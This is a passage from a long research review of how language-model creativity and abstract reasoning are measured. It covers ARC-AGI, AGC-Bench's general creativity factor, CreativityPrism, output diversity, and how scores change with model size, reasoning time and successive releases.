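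The two sets of scores are also hard to compare directly because ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency. On a level the model already completes, halving the number of actions can quadruple the score. The evidence fits a model that improved in general, and most on the kind of test its developer could prepare for, but it can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

Researchers can answer that question only if they control the training themselves. OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark that Yiyou Sun and others published in 2025, makes this possible. It borrows Boden's three kinds of creativity and turns them into three kinds of generalisation, each with its own training and test problems. Suppose a model has learned to add up a list of numbers one by one:

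- *Exploratory* generalisation applies the same skill to a harder case, such as a much longer list.
- *Compositional* generalisation combines it with another skill, such as finding all the primes below 50 and adding them up.
- *Transformative* generalisation needs a new method. To add the numbers from 1 to 1,000, the solver can notice that 1 + 1,000, 2 + 999 and so on all give 1,001, which makes 500 equal pairs.

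The researchers trained Qwen models on such problems, rewarding correct answers. Exploratory generalisation improved clearly, compositional generalisation only a little, and transformative generalisation hardly at all. This is roughly what one would expect if training on a format mostly teaches a model to solve more problems of the same kind. The result doesn't show that larger models or much broader training have the same limit, and which problems count as transformative depends on which methods the designers considered new.

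### Human shortcuts and explanations after the fact

If people also use shortcuts, it would be unfair to expect models not to. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, with up to three attempts at each. The participants solved about 90% of the puzzles in a supervised experiment and 80% in a larger online one. When they made mistakes, many submitted the same wrong grid, which suggests they misread the puzzle in the same way.

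So people also settle on rules the designers didn't intend. Unlike Claude's rule about the second smallest number, their mistakes are ones other people also make. People have an advantage in any study that grades rules as intended or unintended, because the designers chose rules that people find natural. Human participants also never saw the digits that led the models to numerical rules. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from rows of numbers. But they argue that high scores on the text version don't prove humanlike abstraction, and that argument doesn't depend on how people would do on it.

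An unintended rule can be useful in scientific data, where researchers may want patterns that no person would think of. It becomes a problem when a change that matters to people leaves the rule's output the same, as when the colours in a strip change places.

Practice also seems to affect people differently from models. As participants in Ahn and colleagues' study worked through the 75 puzzles, they started drawing sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. They became familiar with the format without getting better at finding rules, though tiredness may have hidden some improvement.

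The other objection is that a model could find the answer in one way and then write down a rule that merely fits it, as people sometimes do when they explain a decision. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid the model produced in more than 90% of the cases they could check, including most of those where the grid was wrong. The stated rules were therefore rarely unrelated to the answers, but this doesn't prove that the models used them, because two different methods can produce the same grid.

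Notes that a model writes while solving a problem are somewhat better evidence. ARC Prize published some of the shorthand that GPT-6 Astra invented during the ARC-AGI-3 games. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. The model wrote this note to choose its next moves, and the note describes the game in terms of objects and what they do, which the ConceptARC rules often did not.

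Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* pairs two letter puzzles that start with the same letters but follow different rules: one uses the next letter in the alphabet and the other uses the previous letter. The researchers copy part of the model's internal activity from the first puzzle into the second and measure how far the answer shifts. If the answer shifts towards the first puzzle's rule, that part of the model carries information about the rule and not just the letters. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for o3, Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

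## Is creativity in models separate from general capability?

Models that write better stories usually also do better on exam questions and programming. If creativity scores only reflected general capability, measuring creativity separately would add little. Schapiro and colleagues used their specificity measure to examine whether individual tests capture something beyond general capability. Another way is to analyse many scores together to see how many separate abilities are needed to explain them.

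### How factor analysis works

The usual way to test this is *factor analysis*, which goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on human intelligence. Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a general factor, *g*, lay behind this. Factor analysis splits the variation in each task's scores into a part shared with other tasks and a part specific to that task. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the method to language models, with models in place of pupils and tasks in place of school subjects. The paper describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. A factor summarises a table of scores and need not correspond to any single mechanism inside the models.

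Suppose many models take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. Researchers first put the tests on the same scale, so that each has a variance of 1 and the total is 3. They then look for the weighted combination of tests that accounts for as much of this total as possible. The amount it accounts for is the first *eigenvalue*, $\lambda_1$. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, then

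$$\lambda_1 = 1 + (k-1)\,r$$

In the example, $\lambda_1$ is 2.6, or 87% of the total of 3. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 1, the amount a single test contributes. A common rule of thumb is therefore to ignore any factor whose eigenvalue is 1 or less. The correlation between a test and the factor is the test's *loading*.

### General factors in ordinary benchmarks

Models that score well on one ordinary benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which uses the order of the models instead of their exact scores. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the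 same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Because scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that an earlier version, with 39 benchmarks, closely reproduced models' scores using one number per model.

Other studies give a wider range of results. Kearns describes one that found three factors, though they were correlated, and another in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. The highest share, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but it is based on only five benchmarks. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a programming test. Some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models, so neither figure is strong evidence.

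In people, *g* typically explains 40–60% of the variance, according to the same paper. The general factor may look stronger in models partly because they differ so much in overall capability. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between tasks. Similarly, among pupils aged five to fifteen, reading and sprinting ability correlate because older children are better at both, even if the two are unrelated among ten-year-olds.

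### One factor across 67 creativity datasets

AGC-Bench applies factor analysis to creativity on the largest scale so far. Beaty and colleagues screened 3,101 papers, found 497 creativity benchmarks and turned 78 datasets into tests they could run. They sorted the 67 text-only datasets into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour. In one task, the model has to use household objects such as pyjamas and an ice cube tray to realign a stuck metal desk drawer. In another, it reads parts of a scientific paper and suggests future research.

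The researchers tested 83 models released between 2024 and 2026 on up to 50 items from each dataset, with reasoning modes off by default. Because the datasets use different scales, the researchers converted each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average model. They then averaged these scores within each of the six domains, giving each model one score per domain.

The first eigenvalue of the six domains was 4.89, so one factor explains 81.5% of the variance (4.89 / 6). By the formula above, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.78 between domains. None of the other five eigenvalues exceeded 0.47, and the domains' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.87 to 0.94. The researchers call the factor *C*, by analogy with *g*.

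A model's average in one domain generally predicts its averages in the others well, though models do have particular strengths. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, for example, came first in problem solving but wasn't among the top five in any other domain.

It is harder to tell whether *C* is creativity, because 58 of the 78 datasets use a formula as their main score. These formulas include exact match, word overlap with a reference text, and the share of answers that a program can read. An original answer can lose points for differing from the reference, and following the required format can earn points even when the answer is dull.

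Beaty and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for datasets scored by formula and those scored by LLM judges. One factor explained 73.6% of the variance in the first group and 85.5% in the second. The factor therefore doesn't depend on one type of scoring, but general competence could also produce it.

### Overlap with reasoning and knowledge

To see how far *C* is just general capability, Beaty and colleagues compared each model's average over the 67 datasets with its scores on other tests. The main ones were letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets, used to measure fluid reasoning, and MMLU-Pro, used to measure knowledge. An appendix adds results compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The last column shows the square of each correlation, which is the proportion of variance the two rankings share.

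| Compared with AGC-Bench | Models | Rank correlation | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics index | 53 | 0.53 | 28% |
| Letter puzzles | 82 | 0.55 | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57 | 0.62 | 38% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 75 | 0.76 | 58% |
| Intelligence Index (many benchmarks combined) | 74 | 0.77 | 59% |
| Coding index | 69 | 0.78 | 60% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 35 | 0.85 | 73% |

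The two main comparisons leave most of the differences between models unexplained, which supports Beaty and colleagues' conclusion that *C* is related to intelligence but separable from it. The Intelligence Index, however, leaves only 41% unexplained. Beaty and colleagues prefer the letter puzzles because the index mixes reasoning with learned knowledge. That is a good reason if the question is about fluid reasoning alone, but a measure of general capability should include both.

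The correlation of 0.77 is close to what Epoch AI found between pairs of ordinary benchmarks. By that standard, creativity as AGC-Bench measures it is no more separate from general capability than one ordinary benchmark is from another. The link is much weaker in people. Schapiro and colleagues cite a correlation of at most 0.37 between divergent thinking and general intelligence, or at most 14% shared variance.

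Beaty and colleagues also held letter-puzzle ability constant, much as the specificity measure does with general capability, and repeated the factor analysis on what was left of the six domain scores. The first eigenvalue was still 4.61, or 76.8% of the variance. A rough calculation shows that this percentage would have stayed high even if *C* were not almost entirely independent of reasoning.

In the original analysis, the common factor accounted for 4.89 units of variance and everything else for 1.11. The ordinary correlation between AGC-Bench and the letter puzzles is 0.53, so holding puzzle scores constant removes about 28% (0.53²) of the factor's variance and leaves 3.52 units. That is still 76% of the remaining 4.63 units, close to the reported figure. Adjusting instead for the Intelligence Index, which has a correlation of 0.67 with AGC-Bench, would remove 45% of the factor's variance,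 but the factor would still explain about 71% of what remained. These calculations assume that capability affects the six domains only through the common factor.

The check shows that the domains share something besides the ability to solve letter puzzles. That could be creativity, but it could also be knowledge or skill at following instructions.

Another result is better evidence that AGC-Bench measures creativity. The researchers had models rate 1,862 existing answers to creative tasks and compared the ratings with those of people. Models that scored higher on AGC-Bench agreed more closely with the human raters, with a correlation of 0.66 across 74 models. Controlling for scores on reasoning and knowledge tests reduced the correlation to 0.34, which means AGC-Bench scores explained about 12% of the remaining variation in agreement. AGC-Bench therefore seems to capture something about creativity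 that the other tests miss, although this task tested only whether models could recognise creative answers, not whether they could produce them.

### People and models on the same tasks

Beaty and colleagues gave people and models the same five tasks: alternative uses, scientific ideas, design problems, metaphors and short stories. After they removed invalid responses, 201 people and 80 models remained. A program used embeddings to score the answers for novelty and diversity, correcting for length.

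The researchers measured how consistently the tasks ranked the participants with *Cronbach's alpha*. For $k$ tasks with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Alpha was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people. With five tasks, these values correspond to average correlations between tasks of about 0.26 and 0.13. A person who is good at metaphors is therefore only slightly more likely than others to be good at design problems. Creativity is more general in models, but a model's score on one task is still a poor predictor of its score on another.

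The best person scored 0.65 standard deviations above the average, and the best model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, scored 0.53. The lead is small, and 201 people had more chances of producing an exceptional score than 80 models. Their answers could be surprisingly similar. When asked for uses for a brick, both joked about phones. The person suggested a visual aid to explain to one's parents why their old phone won't activate, and Kimi suggested a "dumb-phone" for digital detox holidays.

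The five tasks also provide a check on AGC-Bench. If both measure creativity, they should rank the models in much the same order, but the two rankings correlate at only 0.56. Among the 80 models, Mistral's small Ministral 8B ranked 69th on AGC-Bench but third on the five tasks, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 14th on AGC-Bench but last on the five tasks. Correcting for the low consistency of the five tasks would raise the correlation to about 0.70. That is still no higher than AGC-Bench's correlation with the Intelligence Index, which isn't designed to measure creativity.

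### Lower correlations in CreativityPrism

Hou and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from CreativityPrism that success in one domain rarely carries over to another. They tested 17 models on eight tasks in three domains (divergent thinking, creative writing, and logical reasoning with mathematics and code) and calculated 17 scores. The average correlation was 0.49 between scores from the same domain and 0.34 between scores from different domains.

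The correlations were lowest for novelty. A story score that measures how far the meaning shifts from sentence to sentence correlated at −0.25 with a code score that measures the share of programming techniques that don't appear in human solutions. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty always depends on what an answer is compared with, and that this differs between tasks, which may use earlier texts, known solutions or common associations, among others.

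Some of the disagreement also comes from a flaw in the code score, which the researchers acknowledge. The score doesn't require the program to work, so a nonsensical program that avoids every normal technique would get full marks. In the mathematics task, by contrast, a solution counts as novel only if it is correct.

Epoch AI's ordinary benchmarks also correlated more strongly within categories than across them, by a similar margin, so the difference between domains is not specific to creativity. The correlations in CreativityPrism are all lower, however. Small samples probably contribute, since one of the writing tasks consists of only ten short stories per model.

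Much of the apparent conflict with AGC-Bench comes from averaging. Hou and colleagues compared individual scores, while Beaty and colleagues compared averages over many datasets. The quirks of single datasets tend to cancel out in an average, and what the datasets share remains. If $r_w$ is the correlation between scores within a domain, $r_b$ the correlation between scores from different domains, and $n$ the number of scores averaged in each domain, two domain averages correlate at

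$$R = \frac{n\,r_b}{1 + (n-1)\,r_w}$$

AGC-Bench has about 11 datasets per domain. With that many datasets and CreativityPrism's correlations of 0.49 and 0.34, the formula gives an $R$ of 0.63. Six domain averages that all correlate at 0.63 have a first eigenvalue of about 4.16, so a single factor would explain 69% of the variance. So the correlations that Hou and colleagues describe as fragmented would also produce a dominant general factor if each domain's score averaged enough datasets.

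AGC-Bench shows that a model's average over many story datasets predicts its average over many humour datasets. Averages are more reliable than single scores, but someone choosing a model to write advertising slogans needs to know about one task. For that, the lower correlations between individual tasks are the better guide.

The wide range of capability among the models probably strengthens the factor too. Beaty and colleagues repeated the analysis on random sets of 60 of their 83 models and got almost the same result, but a random set still contains both weak and strong models. Analyzing models with similar general capability would be a stricter test.

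### Variety falls as capability rises

Most items in AGC-Bench score a single answer, so the factor provides little information about output diversity. Two of the seven benchmarks that Schapiro and colleagues used do measure diversity, and the table shows how all seven correlate with MMLU-Pro.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | creative writing (users' votes) | 0.87 |
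| EQ-Bench | creative writing (LLM judge) | 0.77 |
| Kombine | blends of unrelated concepts | 0.61 |
| Mazur | creative writing (LLM judges) | 0.47 |
| LiveIdeaBench | research ideas | 0.18 |
| NoveltyBench | output diversity | −0.32 |
| Hivemind | output diversity | −0.59 |

Hivemind gives a model open-ended requests such as "Create a short review of a future movie", collects several answers, and measures how far apart their embeddings are. NoveltyBench includes prompts such as "Tell me a riddle", and an answer scores lower if it is equivalent to an earlier one. NoveltyBench also rewards quality, which may be why its correlation with capability is less negative than Hivemind's.

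These two correlations are based on only about 21 and 24 models. Hivemind's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to −0.2, so it is unlikely to be zero, but NoveltyBench's −0.32 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that more capable models give less varied answers therefore comes mainly from Hivemind.

This is compatible with a general factor in AGC-Bench. A benchmark that scores each answer separately doesn't penalise a model for giving the same excellent answer ten times, but Hivemind does. If stronger models tend to repeat themselves more, scores for single answers can rise with capability while variety falls. A factor analysis that included Hivemind would probably give it a negative loading or put it in a separate factor.

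CreativityPrism seems to contradict this, because the larger commercial and DeepSeek models it tested averaged 0.71 for diversity, compared with 0.57 for the smaller open models. But its diversity scores include the DAT and the flexibility of answers to a Torrance question, which measure variety within a single response rather than across repeated responses.

All the models Schapiro and colleagues compared had been post-trained, and stronger models may have been post-trained differently from weaker ones. The negative correlation therefore can't show whether greater capability itself makes answers more alike or whether the post-training does.

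## Do creativity and abstract reasoning grow with model size and thinking time?

Developers can use more computation by training a bigger language model or by letting the same model think longer before it answers. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the numerical settings that training adjusts, so an 8B model has eight billion of them. Both methods usually raise scores on ordinary benchmarks, but their effects on creativity and abstract reasoning are less consistent.

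The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from comparing models in the same family, because one developer built them in much the same way at about the same time. These comparisons are still imperfect, since the developer may post-train its larger models differently.

### More correct answers, less variety

Designing molecules tests both halves of the standard definition of creativity, because many different molecules can meet the same requirement. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, asked models for molecules with a given property, such as being easy to synthesise or able to pass from the blood into the brain. The models wrote each molecule as a string of characters. Software checked whether the string described a possible molecule and predicted whether that molecule had the property.

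The researchers compared the 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. The larger models met the requirements more often. Nearly all their strings were valid, compared with about 64% to 96% for the 8B models, depending on the requirement. But the larger models repeated themselves more, and their molecules were more alike.

Variety is of little use if it comes from failed attempts, so Tao and colleagues calculated the share of molecules that had the required property, appeared only once in the batch, and were absent from a reference collection of known molecules.

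| Family | 8B model | 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 55.6% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.4% | 12.6% |

In a batch of 100, Llama 3 8B would produce about 56 molecules that count, and the 70B model about 21. The smaller model's advantage probably depends on how easy the requirement is. The models could often produce a drug-like molecule, so repetition greatly affected the result. When the molecule had to bind to a particular protein, success rates fell almost to zero, and variety did not help. A moderately difficult requirement might favour the larger model.

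Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in programming in *CreativeBench* and called it "convergence-by-scaling". They tested models including six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 1.5B to 72B. The benchmark uses two of Boden's categories. Its 1,308 combinational problems require merging code from different fields, such as data processing and graph algorithms. Its 551 exploratory problems forbid the obvious method. For instance, if the first solution uses a loop, the next version of the problem may ban loops.

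The creativity score multiplies quality by novelty. Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Novelty is the distance from an existing program:

$$\text{novelty} = (1 - c) + \left(1 - \frac{m}{t}\right)$$

$c$ is the cosine between the embeddings of the two programs, $t$ is the number of distinct four-character sequences that occur in at least one of them, and $m$ is the number that occur in both. If the cosine is 0.7 and the programs share 60 of their 100 distinct sequences, novelty is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The model's program is compared with the programs it had to merge in combinational problems, and with a solution to the problem before the ban in exploratory ones.

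Larger models were more often correct, but their programs were less divergent. The creativity score can still rise, because it multiplies correctness by novelty. Suppose a small model solves 30% of the problems with a novelty of 1.0, and a large one solves 60% with a novelty of 0.7. Their scores are 0.30 and 0.42, so the large model counts as more creative although its correct programs are less novel. In the actual results, the combinational score rose substantially with size and the exploratory score much less, and at least part of this growth came from better correctness.

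### Semantic entropy

Counting different answers is harder in ordinary language, because two sentences can express the same idea. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning. They gave models 300 problems in each of three areas: improvised repairs and similar practical problems, research ideas, and fiction. At every step of a solution, the model wrote ten candidate next steps. Candidates went into the same group if each implied the other. *Semantic entropy* is then

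$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to group $i$ as a whole.

Suppose someone's keys have fallen behind a radiator. "Hook them with a coat hanger" and "fish them out with a bent hanger" belong to one group, and "lower a magnet on a string" belongs to another. If all ten candidates use the hanger, the entropy is 0. If the model divides its probability equally among four ideas, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the hanger idea gets 70% of the probability and three other ideas get 10% each, the entropy is 0.94. Rewording an idea doesn't change this score, though it can change scores based on wording.

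To check the measure, the researchers asked people which of two models showed a wider range of ideas on 50 practical problems. Semantic entropy agreed with their judgments at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for embedding similarity. Semantic entropy stayed about the same or fell as model size increased, both in Llama models from 8B to 405B and in Vicuna, an early open chatbot, from 7B to 33B.

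High semantic entropy can be a bad sign. Other researchers introduced the measure to detect made-up answers to factual questions, where a model that spreads its probability over several answers is probably unsure. Some of a small model's variety on an open problem may also be confusion. Tan and colleagues use separate LLM judges to check whether a solution works, so the entropy figures alone don't show how many ideas were good. The molecule study is more convincing on this point because it counted only successful molecules.

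On the conditional DAT, which asks for ten different nouns that all relate to a cue word, smaller models gave more novel answers and larger models gave more appropriate ones. This is weaker evidence about size because Nakajima and colleagues sorted the 15 models into "basic", "middle" and "advanced", labels that also reflect speed and the kind of training. Only one pair, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, isolates size reasonably well.

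Neither end of that range was better overall. Nakajima and colleagues found both basic and advanced models on the *Pareto front*, the set of models that no other model beat on both novelty and appropriateness. The larger models therefore balanced the two qualities differently and were not worse at the task as a whole.

### When one number combines several abilities

A single creativity score can hide these opposite trends. In *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rated answers from four tasks for usefulness, originality and surprise. The table shows the resulting creativity scores, out of 100, for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

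| Size | Questions | Code | Stories | Ideas | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 28.7 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 23.9 | 31.9 |
| 14B | 30.8 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 19.5 | 35.0 |
| 32B | 29.7 | 37.5 | 48.8 | 25.7 | 35.4 |
| 72B | 30.0 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 35.3 |

The combined score rises between 7B and 14B and then barely changes, although the largest model is five times the size of the 14B one. Only the code score improves with each increase in size. The 14B model scores highest on stories and lowest on ideas, though differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

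The formula also penalizes larger models for being more confident in their correct answers. On questions with a known answer, usefulness is the percentage of answers that are correct, and surprise is 100 minus the confidence, in per cent, that the model reports in its correct answers. Usefulness rose from 52.8 for the 7B model to 75.5 for the 72B model, while surprise fell from 19.5 to 6.7. If surprise had stayed at 19.5, the 72B model would have scored 34.3 on questions instead of 30.0, a clear improvement on the 7B model's 28.7.

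Stories don't have this problem, because an LLM judge rates all three qualities. As model size grew from 7B to 72B, originality rose from 53.4 to 66.2, while usefulness, which here means coherence and fit, fell from 52.7 to 44.7. This is the reverse of the pattern in molecules and code. So larger models don't always lose novelty, at least when a judge rates single stories instead of comparing many answers.

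AGC-Bench covers far more models, but they come from different families. Beaty and colleagues compared the sizes of 42 open models of known size with their creativity scores across the benchmark's 67 datasets. The rank correlation was 0.69, so the size and creativity rankings share about 48% of their variance.

The correlation drops to 0.37, or 14% shared variance, when size is measured by *active* parameters, the ones a model uses to process each token. A *mixture-of-experts* model leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token, while a *dense* model uses all of them. Google's Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 4 billion active parameters, came 15th of the 83 models. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, with 300 billion parameters in total and 47 billion active, came 28th.

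One possible explanation is that creative tasks draw on a wide range of knowledge, which a model stores across all its parameters, including those inactive for a given word. But the correlation is weaker when dense and mixture-of-experts models are analyzed separately. It was 0.54 among the 22 dense models. Among the 20 mixture-of-experts models, it was 0.33 for total size and 0.18 for active size, neither statistically significant. Differences in age and training between the two groups may explain some of the overall correlation of 0.69.

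This positive correlation doesn't contradict the molecule results, because AGC-Bench mostly scores single answers and hardly registers repetition.

### Small models trained from scratch

Researchers who train the models themselves can change size without changing anything else. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) did this with an artificial task in *Combinatorial Creativity*. They built a network of invented concepts with a letter on every link, and trained models on the individual links. The models then had to write a path between two distant concepts from memory. The path had to include certain letters and avoid others.

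The novelty $N$ and utility $U$ of a path are

$$N = \alpha_h h + \alpha_r S, \qquad U = (1 + \alpha_I |I|)(1 + \alpha_X |X|)$$

where $h$ is the number of links, $S$ is the average of $-\ln w$ over the path, with $w$ the frequency of each link's letter, and $|I|$ and $|X|$ are the numbers of required and forbidden letters. The researchers choose the constants $\alpha$. If the path breaks any condition, $U$ is 0. A model's creativity is the average of $U \times N$.

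Suppose all the constants are 1 and a path has three links whose letters have frequencies of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Then $S$ is 1.53 and $N$ is 4.53. If the prompt required one letter and forbade another, $U$ is 2 × 2 = 4 and the path scores about 18. A path that uses the forbidden letter scores zero, even if it is more unusual.

The researchers trained models with about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters. Creativity rose with both size and the amount of training. At 100 million parameters, models with about eight layers were more creative than shallower or deeper ones. A developer can therefore change how creative a model is on this task by changing its depth while keeping its size the same.

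Novelty fell as the number of conditions grew, and it fell at least as much in the larger models. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off may explain why today's models propose research ideas that are novel but impractical. This is a large extrapolation, since even an 8B model is 80 times the size of the largest one they trained. The trade-off may also come partly from the task, because the researchers measured novelty relative to simple one-link paths, not to the most novel path that the conditions still allowed.

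### Abstract reasoning and the ARC-AGI-1 record

The best-known evidence against relying on model size to improve abstract reasoning comes from early scores on ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize's report on o3's breakthrough score, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Over those four years, developers enormously increased *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and scores on many ordinary benchmarks climbed. GPT-4 also did no better than GPT-3 on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles.

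Then, in December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7%. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%.

The jump from 5% to 75.7% can't be credited to thinking time alone, because the training changed too. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, and the training data included public ARC puzzles.

The two o3 scores are a better test of how computation affects performance because they come from one model. The higher score used 172 times as much computation, or about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added only about 1.6 percentage points. But the lower score left little room for improvement, and the extra computation closed almost half of the remaining gap to 100%. Much of that computation went into more attempts at each puzzle rather than one longer attempt. On ConceptARC, simply raising o3's reasoning setting from low to medium increased accuracy by 9 points.

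Thinking time may help here because finding a rule involves trial and error. A model that reasons in writing can propose a rule, try it on each demonstration and drop it if it fails, while a model that answers at once has to get the whole grid right without testing its rule this way.

Size still matters less on these puzzles than one might expect. The small specialised model that won the foundation's 2025 competition did far better on ARC-AGI-2 than o3 had. This shows that suitable training can make up for having far fewer parameters, but not that small models are good general reasoners.

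### Thinking time on open-ended tasks

It isn't obvious that longer thinking should help with an open-ended request, which has no demonstrations to check an answer against. Beaty and colleagues tested this by running ten models with reasoning on and off on the five tasks that people had also taken, which include listing uses for a brick and writing short stories. In a separate experiment, they told 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective".

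They express both results as

$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean of the differences}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}$$

where each difference is between the same model's scores under the two conditions. Reasoning gave a $d_z$ of 0.34 and the creative instruction 1.40. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 63% of models would improve with reasoning and 92% with the instruction.

The researchers conclude that the test is more sensitive to creativity than to reasoning. However, the ratio of about four to one is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the experiments used different models. The reasoning group included several smaller, cheaper models and excluded Anthropic's Claude models because the software didn't reliably switch their reasoning off. With only ten models, a $d_z$ of 0.34 is also hard to distinguish from zero if each model counts once.

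The two experiments also used different comparisons. The prompting experiment compared "be creative" with an instruction to be effective, which may push a model towards conventional answers and so widen the gap between the two prompts. The reasoning experiment had no such opposing instruction. The score also rewards novelty and diversity, which is close to what "be creative" means. A check found that 99.4% of the answers in the prompting experiment were valid, but valid answers can still be poor.

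He and colleagues' comparison of QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B is much more favourable to reasoning. Alibaba built QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on the same base as Qwen2.5-32B, so the two are the same size.

| Model | Questions | Code | Stories | Ideas | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.7 | 37.5 | 48.8 | 25.7 | 35.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.3 | 56.4 | 77.9 | 45.5 | 54.3 |

The gain of 18.9 points is more than five times the gain from increasing Qwen2.5 from 7B to 72B. But QwQ-32B also received extra training, so longer thinking may not explain all of it. Beaty and colleagues avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same model, and they found a much smaller effect. The scoring differs too. An LLM judge rated the stories and ideas here, and such judges may favour the kind of text that reasoning models write.

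Size may matter more in reasoning models. In Alibaba's later Qwen3 family, where both models tested were reasoning models, the combined score rose from 40.2 at 8B to 58.3 at 235B. This suggests to He and colleagues that reasoning improves creativity more in larger models. Two sizes are weak evidence for that, and QwQ-32B scored within four points of the 235B model, which is about seven times its size.

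Wang and colleagues found in CreativeBench that reasoning mainly improved performance on exploratory problems, in which the model has to work around a ban, rather than on combinational ones. The model can check its draft against the ban, much as it can check an answer against the demonstrations in an ARC puzzle. They directly compared performance with thinking on and off only in the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models, so larger models may behave differently.

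### Growth with size, with thinking time or with neither

The abilities divide roughly as follows.

| Ability | Larger models | More thinking time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting stated requirements | clear gains in molecules and code | gains in code with banned methods |
| Quality of single creative answers | gains overall, uneven between tasks | small gain from switching reasoning on; large gain after reasoning training |
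| Variety across answers | usually unchanged or lower | no clear gain |
| Finding abstract rules | little gain from 2020 to 2024 | clear gains |

Variety is the ability most likely to grow with neither model size nor thinking time, but the evidence on thinking time is limited. Beaty and colleagues included diversity in their score and did not find a large effect of reasoning. The other comparisons mostly concern correctness or the quality of single answers.

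The evidence on size is also dated. The family comparisons rely mainly on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Vicuna, and the one fully controlled experiment used models far smaller than any current chatbot. Outside researchers can't repeat these comparisons with the strongest models of 2026, because the developers generally don't publish parameter counts. They can track scores across successive releases instead, but every release changes size, training and thinking time together.

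## Have they risen as fast as benchmark scores across model releases?

Abstract reasoning scores have risen as fast as scores on ordinary benchmarks since early 2025, and may have risen faster for a time. Creativity scores show no such clear rise, and models from different companies now seem to give more similar answers to open-ended requests. The apparent size of these differences depends heavily on which models researchers compare and which scale they use.

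### Yardsticks for task performance

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale, has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set GPT-5's score at 150. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later update reports a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

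The index uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model, with a benchmark in place of the second competitor. If a model with capability $C$ gets a share $p$ of a benchmark right, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha(C - D)$$

where $D$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha$ is how steeply scores on it rise. The left side is the *log-odds* of the score, which is 0 at 50% and 2.9 at 95%. If capability rises steadily, the log-odds on every benchmark rise steadily too, while the percentage climbs fast in the middle and slowly near 0% and 100%.

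METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses *time horizons* instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. In March METR revised its method, which cut recent values by up to 20%. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure, or about 8-fold growth a year.

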